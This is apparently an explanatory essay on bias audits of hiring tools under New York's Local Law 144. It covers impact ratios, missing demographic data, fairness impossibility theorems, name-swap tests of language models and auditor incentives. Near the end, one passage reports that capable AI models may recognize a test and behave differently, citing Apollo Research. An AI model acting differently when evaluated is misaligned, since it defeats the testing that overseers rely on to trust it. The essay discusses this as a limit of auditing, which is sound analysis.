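The rule gives little guidance on this last point. It has one calculation for tools that select people and another for tools that score them, and a tool that turns a score into a pass or a fail seems to do both. The Institute for Workplace Equality had asked DCWP to require whichever calculation was closer to the tool's actual use. The New York Civil Liberties Union wanted to stop employers from using a tool in a way that differs materially from what the auditor examined, including with a different cut-off. *Written Comments from Merve Hickok* (Hickok, 2023) asked for the audit criteria to include design choices such as cut-offs. DCWP adopted none of these suggestions, so a vendor can give the same median-based audit to customers who each choose their own cut-offs.

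### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Auditors can calculate rates only for applicants whose sex and race they know. Applicants give this information voluntarily, and many vendors avoid collecting it for privacy reasons. Some of it was missing in 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and in several the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. DCWP requires the auditor to publish the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown but excludes them from the ratios.

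Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Let a_app be the number of known applicants in a group, a_sel the number of them selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would have to lie between two limits:

a_sel / (a_app + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a_sel + x) / (a_app + x)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected every unknown applicant, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the published rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

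DCWP's résumé example mentions 250 people of unknown sex or race. For Black applicants, a_app is 390 and a_sel is 170, so the limits are

170 / (390 + 250) = 0.266 and (170 + 250) / (390 + 250) = 0.656

The white selection rate is 0.517, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants belong to the various groups in the same proportions as the known ones. About 38 of the 250 would then be Black, and the range narrows to between 0.77 and 0.94. The same calculation for two other groups, treating all 250 as unknown in both respects, gives:

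| Group | Published ratio | Range if all 250 belong to the group | Range if the 250 are spread in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 0.81 to 1.17 | 0.89 to 1.08 |
| Black applicants | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 | 0.77 to 0.94 |
| Native American applicants | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 | 0.77 to 0.95 |

Some upper figures exceed 1 because the method leaves the comparison group's rate unchanged. For a group as large as women, 250 missing people make a moderate difference, but for the 41 known Native American applicants, the first range is so wide that the published 0.85 is almost uninformative.

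Across the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants whose group was unknown belonged to the group in question, and 28% could be if those applicants were spread proportionally across groups. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the first assumption is unlikely to hold and call these bounds demonstrative.

The 28% is also unrealistic, because it still assumes that the tool rejected every unknown applicant, although it relaxes the assumption about which groups they belong to. If the tool had selected unknown members of each group at the same rate as known ones, the published ratios would be correct. Both percentages also include ratios that were already below 0.8 when published. They are therefore good evidence that a published ratio above 0.8 often doesn't establish that a tool meets the four-fifths rule, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how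 many tools violate it.

The proportional assumption may also be wrong. Jiahao Chen, who runs an auditing consultancy, told DCWP that people are more likely to withhold such information when belonging to a group carries a stigma or could harm them. Gerchick and colleagues reached a similar view after reviewing research on how employers collect this data.

DCWP requires audits to report only the number of unknown applicants. The employer or vendor usually also knows how the tool treated them, even if nobody knows their race, and Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish that. Publishing it would easily remove some of the uncertainty. If the tool had selected 120 of the 250, at most 130 rejected applicants could be missing from the figures for Black applicants, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.63.

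### What a common number is good for

Several critics of DCWP's formula still wanted the agency to prescribe one. The Institute for Workplace Equality, which had called the ratio of averages fundamentally flawed, agreed that all auditors should use the same method. Chen disagreed and asked DCWP to allow a range of valid measures, with statistical tests, rather than write any single measure or threshold into the rule. That would suit a careful auditor, but it would also let a less careful one try several measures and publish the most flattering result.

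The impact ratio is more practical than most rival measures because an auditor needs to know only who applied and who advanced. Measures based on a tool's error rates also require knowing who would have done the job well, which employers seldom learn about people they turned away. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino accept this argument, though they call the ratio limited and misleading as a test of fairness. Parity pointed out that a tool can have excellent ratios even if it makes wild guesses about everyone.

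Because the auditors had used roughly the same statistics, outsiders could also study their results together. Gerchick and colleagues combined 116 audits into one data set and found that every ratio below 0.8 came from a comparison by race, or by race and sex together, and none from a comparison by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results that contained such a ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The others showed no clear pattern. Nobody could probably have learned this if each audit had used a different measure. The analysis of missing data was possible only because DCWP had added the count of unknown applicants to its final rule.

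The numbers are much less useful for comparing two employers. If one posts a ratio of 0.94 and another posts 0.82, the first may have pooled its data with other firms', used a different comparison group, or left out more applicants. Comparing the same employer over time is difficult too. Gerchick and colleagues had pairs of reports from 2023 and 2024, but some of the later ones seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and without version numbers it was hard to tell whether the tool had changed. In 86% of audits, they could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which DCWP requires employers to post. In some tables, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections beside it.

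A common number helps researchers who study many audits at once, and it exposes gaps, including gaps in the audits themselves. It is of little use to a job seeker who finds one audit on an employer's website. A low ratio from a large sample is a reason to look further. A high ratio could reflect a fair tool, but it could also result from a pool of other firms' applicants, a cut-off that nobody uses, or made-up data. Yet one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group.

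## Why common definitions of fairness cannot all be met

The impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, but does not measure whether it selected the right people. Other definitions of fairness compare the tool's mistakes about each group, or how far an employer can trust its recommendations for each group. Each definition seems reasonable, but almost no tool can mathematically satisfy them all if one group has a larger share of qualified applicants than another.

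### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers studying educational and employment tests knew in the 1960s and 1970s that some definitions of fairness conflict. The modern results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend, using a questionnaire that does not ask about race. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among people who reoffended, white defendants were about twice as likely as Black defendants to have a low-risk score.

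Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. About the same share of Black and white defendants with such a score reoffended. Other researchers found that this was also roughly true for each individual score.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analyzed the records of 6,150 of these defendants and found that both sides' factual claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended within two years, compared with 39% of white defendants. She showed that when reoffending rates differ this much, a tool whose high-risk scores are equally reliable for both groups must have different error rates for each.

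### The arithmetic

Her argument works just as well for hiring. Four quantities describe how a tool treats a group of applicants:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group's applicants who are qualified.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the selected applicants who are qualified.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of the qualified applicants whom the tool rejects.
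- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of the unqualified applicants whom the tool selects.

In a group of N applicants, the tool selects N × p × (1 − FNR) qualified people and N × (1 − p) × FPR unqualified people. The PPV fixes the proportion between these two numbers. If it is 0.8, for example, the tool selects one unqualified person for every four qualified ones. In general, the number of unqualified people selected is (1 − PPV)/PPV times the number of qualified people selected:

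(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's equation:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the second and third factors are the same for both. The first factor depends on the base rate, so the group with the larger share of qualified people has the higher false positive rate.

Suppose that 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and that 50 are qualified in group A and 20 in group B. The tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups. It selects 40 of the 50 qualified people in group A and 10 of the 50 unqualified, a false positive rate of 20%. It selects 16 of the 20 qualified people in group B and 4 of the 80 unqualified, a false positive rate of 5%. An unqualified applicant in group A is therefore four times as likely to be selected as one in group B.

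The same equation applies to COMPAS, with reoffending in place of being qualified. The first factor is 0.51/0.49 = 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.39/0.61 = 0.64 for white defendants. Even with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, Black defendants would have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high as white defendants. ProPublica's gap was larger because the false negative rates differed too. Chouldechova calculated that to close the gap in false positive rates while keeping the PPVs equal, the tool would have had to give low-risk scores to about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, which would have made it a much worse predictor.

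Moving the cut-off does not close the gap in error rates between groups either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and finds a gap at every cut-off.

All three measures can still be equal across groups if the base rates are equal, and they are equal if the tool never makes a mistake. The equation also allows a tool that never selects an unqualified person but misses the same share of qualified people in each group. Its PPV is 1 and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever the base rates.

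Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for tools that give each person a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70% are qualified, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
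- Balance for the negative class: unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the data allow perfect prediction. The proof is short enough to carry out on groups A and B. Let x be the average score of unqualified people and y the average score of qualified people. By the two balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of qualified people in it, so

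Group A: 50x + 50y = 50

Group B: 80x + 20y = 20

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every unqualified person must score 0 and every qualified person must score 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions.

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies even to a tool that selects no unqualified people but misses some qualified ones. Calibration covers low scores as well as high ones, and a person rejected by that tool would have a different chance of being qualified depending on their group. The theorem also holds however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a panel of human judges would not avoid it.

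### Where the impact ratio fits

The tool in the example selects 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, so its impact ratio is 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The share of a group that a tool selects is p × (1 − FNR)/PPV. If the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the impact ratio is therefore the ratio of the base rates, here 0.2/0.5. Making the tool more accurate does not change that. A perfect tool would select exactly the 50 and 20 qualified people, so its impact ratio would also be 0.4.

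To reach a ratio of 0.8 without changing anything for group A, the tool must select 40 people from group B, at most 20 of whom can be qualified. If it instead selected 20 people from group B, it could select only 25 from group A and would have to reject at least half of the qualified people there.

The table compares several tools for the same 200 applicants. Each pair of figures is for group A and then group B.

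| Tool | Number selected | PPV | FNR | FPR | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal PPV and FNR | 50, 20 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 5% | 0.40 |
| Equal error rates | 50, 32 | 80%, 50% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 0.64 |
| Ratio of 0.8, best case for group B | 50, 40 | 80%, 50% | 20%, 0% | 20%, 25% | 0.80 |
| Ratio of 0.8 and equal error rates | 60, 48 | 67%, 33% | 20%, 20% | 40%, 40% | 0.80 |
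| Perfect | 50, 20 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0.40 |

The fourth tool passes the four-fifths rule and treats equally qualified people alike on average. It does both by being inaccurate, and two-thirds of the people it selects from group B are unqualified. If the law required a ratio of exactly 1 along with equal error rates, the tool would have to select unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones, which is no better than choosing at random.

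*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) sorts the usual definitions into three families: equal selection rates, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same in each group. When base rates differ between groups, no useful score can fully satisfy more than one of these families unless it is perfect, and even a perfect score has unequal selection rates.

### What a law can still ask for

An auditor with the right data could still fill in every cell of the table and publish it, and a law that requires only disclosure could mandate this. Local Law 144 requires auditors to report one of the columns and sets no pass mark, so it doesn't conflict with the theorems.

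When a law requires a tool to be "free of bias" without saying by which definition, each side in a dispute can choose the definition that suits it, and the law provides no basis for preferring one over the other. The vendor of the first tool in the table can truthfully report that its recommendations are equally reliable for both groups, and a rejected applicant from group B can truthfully report an impact ratio of 0.4. The COMPAS dispute was of the same kind, and more data would not have settled it.

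An employer can see how the people it hired turned out, which gives it some evidence about the PPV. But the false negative rate also depends on how the people it rejected would have done, which it can't see. So the evidence a vendor would like to cite is easier to get than some of the evidence an applicant would need.

If a law required tools to pass every fairness test, nearly every tool would be illegal where base rates differ, and whoever enforced the law would in effect decide which tools to tolerate. A more sensible approach is to choose a definition for each use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a closer look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. For a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold,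 it suggests calibration. The screening example also fits a first-stage hiring tool, where the main harm is that qualified people never get an interview. But calling that the main harm is a judgment about which mistakes matter most, and the theorems don't settle it.

Adding more tests would not produce a certificate of fairness either. Smola and Smola prove that if two groups differ at all in the data that a tool uses, the tool can pass any finite list of tests and still fail another one, even when the base rates are equal. This result matters less than it sounds, because they count a difference in the average of any function of the data as a failed test. Many such differences would bother nobody, such as one group having slightly more applicants with exactly four years of experience. The theorem is a good reason not to let an auditor certify a tool as "fair" without saying which tests it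 passed, but it is not a reason to stop testing.

### Settling for nearly equal

The theorems concern exact equality, which regulators rarely require. The four-fifths rule, for example, allows one group's selection rate to be as low as 80% of another's. The question for regulators is therefore how much of the conflict disappears when some inequality is allowed.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, kept the calibration requirement but required only one type of error rate to be equal across groups. This is often possible, but if nobody can improve the tool for the group it serves worse, the only way to equalize the error rate is to make the tool worse for the other group. Their method does this by replacing a random share of the better-served group's scores with that group's average score.

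Suppose that qualified people in one group fall short of a perfect score by 0.40 on average, and those in the other by 0.30. The second group has a base rate of 0.3, so giving everyone in it the average score would raise its shortfall to 0.70. To bring it up to 0.40, the tool must withhold the individual scores of

(0.40 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 25%

of the group, chosen by lot. Pleiss and colleagues show that no other calibrated method would make fewer errors, and they find the result hard to accept in hospitals or courts. When they equalized false negatives between men and women in a data set on incomes, the gap in false positives grew. With COMPAS the method did not work at all. Even giving every white defendant the same average score would not have raised their false positive rate to that of Black defendants. They suggest that practitioners may do better to choose one goal.

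Bell, Bynum and colleagues are more hopeful in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023). They let the PPV, FNR and FPR each differ between groups by a small tolerance, and searched for combinations of values that fit. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many solutions when base rates differed by up to ten points, and sometimes by up to twenty.

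In later tests on real data, including exam results in Ukraine and loans in Taiwan, only 3 of 32 cases had no solution. One of the three involved a gap of just six points between male and female students, on an outcome that only 7% of students had. Solutions were easier to find when base rates were near 50%, so they would be harder to find for jobs where few applicants are qualified.

These results show that suitable sets of people exist, but not that a tool could find them. Bell and colleagues gave their program each person's outcome, which no employer knows when selecting people, and they leave finding an actual model as an open problem. They also show that comparing combinations of race and sex, as New York requires, tends to widen the gaps in base rates and leave fewer suitable sets.

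A tolerance can make error rates and predictive values compatible, particularly for accurate tools, but it doesn't help much with the impact ratio, which New York's employers have to publish. Suppose the example above used a better tool, with a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups. Its false positive rates would be 4.2% in group A and 1.1% in group B. One rate is about four times the other, but they are within five points of each other, so the tool would pass Bell and colleagues' three tests despite a difference of 30 points in base rates. Its impact ratio would still be 0.4.

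Other ways around the theorems change the problem. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who adjust their behavior to the rule, and shows that some rules then produce equal error rates and equal PPVs. By Chouldechova's equation, such a rule would normally have to equalize the base rates, perhaps by giving more people in one group a reason to train for the job. That could be a good policy aim, but an auditor examining last year's applicants must take their qualifications as given. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives an example in which calibration and balance are compatible even though the groups' average outcomes differ, but only because the outcome is not a simple yes or no.

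### Whether all the definitions matter

Perhaps the conflict is harmless because most of these definitions are not requirements of fairness. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) argues for this view with an imaginary game. Each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. It ignores the rooms, and no method could predict better.

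Room 1 has twelve people with a 0.75 coin and eight with a 0.125 coin. Room 2 has ten people with a 0.6 coin and ten with a 0.4 coin. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, each room has ten heads, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm's results are not:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |

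Hedden considers eleven statistical definitions of fairness, and the algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups. It makes more mistakes in Room 2 only because the coins there are harder to predict. Since the algorithm is plainly fair, he concludes that none of the ten definitions it violates is necessary for fairness.

The example shows that a gap in error rates does not prove that a prediction is unfair. But Hedden grants that such a gap may be evidence of unfairness, and that race, unlike a room number, affects people's opportunities and behavior. *People are not coins*, a reply that one of its authors summarizes in Hertweck (2023), argues that morally different kinds of prediction need different constraints.

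Calibration alone also provides little guarantee of equitable decisions, as Sharad Goel argues in the abstract of a talk posted as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. A tool could give every applicant in group A a score of 0.5 and every applicant in group B a score of 0.2. Those scores match the share of each group that is qualified, so the tool is perfectly calibrated. But an employer with a cut-off of 0.3 would reject everyone in group B, including the 20 who are qualified. An auditor who checked only calibration would pass this tool, though Hedden would probably object to it too, because he thinks fairness may also require ignoring group membership.

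Hedden's most useful point for lawmakers is that a prediction differs from the decision someone bases on it. An employer can use a fair score unfairly, and the better remedy may then be to change the cut-off or the training on offer rather than the score. His view also fits reasonably well with the federal guidelines on hiring, which treat a low impact ratio as evidence against an employer, who can answer it by validating the test.

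### When the records are biased

The discussion so far depends on knowing who is qualified, but auditors have only records, which may be wrong in ways that differ between groups. Chouldechova raises this problem about her own data. COMPAS is meant to predict whether people will reoffend, but the data show only those who were caught. According to the FBI figures she cites, the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, comparing error rates can mislead.

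In hiring, the record might be a manager's rating. Suppose 40 people in group B are qualified but the managers recognize only 20 of them. According to the records, the first tool in the table missed a fifth of the qualified people in group B. But it selected only 20 people from the group, so it actually missed at least half of the 40.

The theorems apply to whatever outcomes are recorded, and the auditor has to work with those records even though the gap in base rates may itself be a product of discrimination. Some critics conclude from that possibility that the theorems are beside the point. They are partly right, because if the true base rates were equal, a tool could in principle satisfy all the definitions when judged against the truth. But biased records make the auditor's position worse, because the measures still conflict and none of those that rely on the records can be trusted.

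Correcting the data can leave a disparity that the usual measures don't detect. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared equal on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from experiments with matched applications. The impact ratio avoids this problem only by ignoring qualifications.

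### Changing only the name

A different definition of bias relies on matched applications and needs no base rates. A researcher sends out two applications that are identical except for details that signal race or sex, such as the name, and checks whether the responses differ. Social scientists have tested human employers this way for decades.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tried the method on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. They took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a video interview transcript. They made eight versions of each application, changing names, pronouns and similar details to suggest a man or a woman who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated the candidates from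 1 to 5.

The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated minority candidates moderately higher than white ones. Neither rewording one model's instructions nor moving the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia made much difference. Those models are now long out of date, and other studies from the same period found gaps in the opposite direction. The results are therefore weak evidence about any current product, but the method is still useful.

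Gaebler and colleagues also calculated impact ratios for one model on the original applications. With a cut-off of 5, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. With a cut-off of 4 it selected them less often, and with a cut-off of 3 the rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and the ratios could not show whether the model favored a group or the group had better applicants. The matched applications ruled out the second explanation, because each set of eight had the same qualifications.

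An auditor can run such a test without knowing any real applicant's race or how anyone performed in the job, which avoids two of the worst gaps in New York's data. But the test finds only one kind of bias. A tool that doesn't receive names will pass, even if it lowers people's scores for attending a particular school or living in a particular neighborhood. The warehouse lifting test that fails most women will also pass, because changing an applicant's name doesn't change how much they can lift.

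This definition can also conflict with the others. Chouldechova notes that one way to equalize error rates is to give each group its own cut-off. With separate cut-offs, changing the name on an application from one typical of group A to one typical of group B could turn a rejection into an interview, which would count as bias under the matched test.

### General-purpose models

A hiring tool has one main use and a fairly definite set of applicants, but the same LLM can rank résumés and edit personal letters. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that the usual definitions of fairness either make no sense for such a model as a whole or are impossible to apply in practice.

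One familiar approach is to hide race and sex from the model. A bank can delete a column from a table of loan applicants, but ordinary text contains many clues to who wrote it and whom it describes, and LLMs are good at detecting them. Removing the clues can also make the text incoherent. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a woman who found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. The sentence no longer makes sense if her origin is removed.

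Comparing groups is also hard for an LLM, because it is unclear which people to compare. A court can check a risk tool on its own defendants, but an LLM has no fixed set of users or tasks. Those tasks also have conflicting requirements. A lender may want a model to ignore sex, whereas a doctor may need it to consider pregnancy, so adjusting the model for one task can make it worse at another.

Finally, a system can be unfair even when each of its parts is fair. Suppose an employer runs the same applicants through two screening tools, each of which passes 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and interviews only those who pass both. Each tool has a perfect impact ratio. But if the tools pass the same 50 men and each pass a different half of the women, the employer interviews 50 men and no women. LLM products often chain several models together, so auditing each model separately could miss this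 kind of disparity.

"The Impossibility of Fair LLMs" does not prove a theorem. Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop the argument mathematically and that new definitions might get around it. Their claim that the older definitions cannot be satisfied together in the real world, even approximately, is too strong, because Bell and colleagues found that they approximately can be when gaps in base rates are small. But their advice to test a model in a specific use, with the people and harms of that use in mind, is sound. If an LLM ranks applicants for nursing jobs, a law can require much the same audit as for any other hiring tool. A law that requires an audit of the same LLM for "bias" in general leaves the auditor to choose the task, the population and the definition.

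These theorems all concern how a tool's results compare between groups of people. They do not cover whether an AI model deceives its users or could help someone cause a catastrophe, because neither is a comparison between groups. Definitions of those properties may also conflict, but the mathematics of fairness does not show that they do.

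## What auditors decide and who pays them

If a law doesn't say which definition of bias to use, the auditor usually has to pick one before the audit can begin. New York prescribed a formula, but auditors there still decide which records to put into it. They also have to find out which version of the tool the records describe, since the vendor may have changed it. They decide how much access to demand, whether to advise the client as well as judge it, and whether to call any result a pass. The client pays for the audit and can hire a different auditor next year.

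An auditor who wanted a good result could drop some records. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, leaving out 20 of the rejected women raises the impact ratio from 0.8 to 1. Few auditors would be so crude, but an auditor could get a similar effect by choosing which months of data to include.

### What New York's auditors described

Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. There were 17 interviewees according to the conference version of their paper and 16 according to the preprint. They sent 42 invitations, partly through their own contacts, and some auditors with published reports declined. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what can happen in these audits than of how often it happens.

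One auditor, whom the paper calls P14, said DCWP's guidance contained almost nothing on how to sample data. An auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". P14 and others said they would never do this, but readers of the published table couldn't tell if an auditor had.

Getting the data at all was often harder. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and has no obligation to the auditor. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems and sensitive data, and two auditors said that non-disclosure agreements between clients and vendors had blocked access. P14 described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to be aggressive to get the data. Auditors can finish the job and collect the fee with only partial records, which gives them a reason not to press too hard.

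DCWP forbids auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex, but interviewees said the practice continued, often by guessing from names. In one case a client had no data on gender and assumed an even split, because the national population is about half male and half female. A ratio based on that assumption does not measure how the tool treated men and women.

### Judging the client and advising it

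The interviewees did not agree on what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, for example by organizing their data. Others carried out the audit and wrote the report. Some gave advice on reducing bias, and two certified that somebody else had done an audit properly. Several firms offered more than one of these services.

P5 and P6, who helped clients prepare for audits, refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor must not give advice. P3, from a law firm, saw no conflict between advising and auditing. P14 wanted more flexibility about independence because working closely with clients on their data made audits better. Two others pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law on corporate accounting, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

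An auditor who helps a client fix its records may well produce more accurate ratios. But advice paid better than the audit itself, according to P5 and P6, and a firm that hopes to sell advice has a reason not to upset the client. New York's rule doesn't specifically address advice, but it excludes anyone involved in developing the tool, so an auditor who recommends changes to the tool could arguably become ineligible to audit it the following year.

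Some employers had another department of their own company do the audit, believing that department was independent. Those audits did not comply, because DCWP's rule excludes anyone who works for the employer. An employer can easily make this mistake when nobody has to approve its choice of auditor.

The interviewees also reported benefits. P14 said that the law, for all its faults, had made clients think about responsible use of AI and gather the facts about each system in one document. P5 said that ordinary staff learned from such a document that they could have a say in how their company used AI. Some clients began by denying that their tools could be biased. P8 had met companies that thought bias was impossible because they collected no data on ethnicity or gender. P14 compared the process to the stages of grief, with clients insisting that they had sent the wrong data, then despairing,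 and finally accepting the result. P2 said that some clients shared little data at first but gave full access once early results suggested a problem.

These changes could matter more to applicants than a table on a website. However, the people reporting them sell the services involved, and the study did not measure whether any tool became fairer. P14 made the most striking remarks on both sides, so much of this evidence comes from one person's experience.

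### Criteria fixed in advance

Lam and colleagues try to limit the auditor's discretion by publishing their criteria before the audit starts. For instance, the company must justify its definition of a positive outcome, and the auditor then judges whether interview rates or hiring rates would have been the better basis for the ratio. The auditor also checks the company's evidence, perhaps by watching staff repeat a calculation, and reports on each criterion separately.

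The three parts of their audit (impact calculations, governance and risk assessment) are meant to inform one another. Suppose the risk assessment finds that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor checking the impact ratios should then ask whether they account for this. A ratio based on the median score would not, because the first page shows only a small fraction of the applicants.

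Lam and colleagues also require a test of whether differences in selection rates are statistically significant, which DCWP does not. P14 pointed out a problem with such tests. Analysts traditionally choose which groups to compare before looking at the data, but in New York the comparison group is whichever has the highest selection rate, and the highest of several rates is partly due to chance. If seven groups of 50 applicants each have a true selection rate of 50%, the highest observed rate will typically be near 60% and the lowest near 40%. The ratio between them would be about two-thirds even though the tool treats every group alike, and an ordinary significance test on those two groups would exaggerate the evidence of a difference.

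Written criteria make it easier to see what an auditor did, but these bind only the firm that wrote them, and another firm can use a shorter list or none. Lam and colleagues say that little or nothing stops auditors from winning clients by making their audits as easy as possible to pass. Companies can then shop around for a favorable opinion, and an auditor with strict rules on independence is at a commercial disadvantage. The incentive Lam and colleagues describe is real, though their own firm would gain if the law held its rivals to similar standards.

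Bias auditors also lack an agreed vocabulary for their results, so two who each report a "pass" may mean different things by it. Financial auditors, by contrast, choose among four types of opinion, each with a fixed meaning. One of these is the disclaimer, in which the auditor states that they have no opinion and explains why.

### Access and the burden of proof

An auditor can examine a system's training data, its training method, its general design, or the finished system itself. Cen and Alur argue that only examining the finished system gives firm evidence about what it does, because the same data, method or design can produce models that behave differently. They therefore want every auditor to have at least black-box access, which lets them submit any input and see the output, but not see how the system works.

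New York's auditors can do the required calculations without black-box access, using a table of past applicants and their results. But that table contains only cases that have occurred. With black-box access, an auditor could also test the tool on matched applications, or on kinds of applicants who have rarely applied.

An auditor with only black-box access learns little about why a company built a system as it did. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training method might have led the company to reconsider the weighting.

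They also say that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. That is reasonable for software that scores résumés, but not for the most capable AI models, which may recognize a test and behave differently. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, lists this among the limits of testing only the finished model in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It adds that some of the worst risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. An auditor who examines the wrong version of such a model may have no chance of finding the problem.

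The auditor also has to decide what to presume when the evidence is weak. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of a requirement written as g ≤ 0. If a law required an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for women compared with men, g would be

g = 0.8 × (men's selection rate) − (women's selection rate)

Suppose an employer hands over 40 records, in which 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women advanced. The ratio is 0.7, but a tool with a true ratio of 0.8 would produce a ratio this low or lower more than one time in three. An auditor who presumes that the employer complies has too little evidence to conclude otherwise. If the employer had handed over 4,000 records with the same rates, such a tool would almost never produce a ratio that low, and the auditor could report a breach.

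If the auditor presumes a breach until the employer proves compliance, the employer has an incentive to hand over more data, rather than the little that a presumption of compliance encourages. Selecting 10 out of 20 people in both groups would not be enough to prove compliance, even though the rates are equal. At the usual 5% error rate, an employer with equal selection rates of 50% would need records for about 110 men and 110 women. DCWP mentions statistical significance without saying which presumption applies.

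All this requires someone to have written down g. If the law has not, the auditor chooses the requirement as well as the presumption.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Gujarat already had more safeguards than New York. The regulator certified the auditors, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

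The system still worked badly. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. At the prices they charged, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one with four features:

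- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditors' pay came from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

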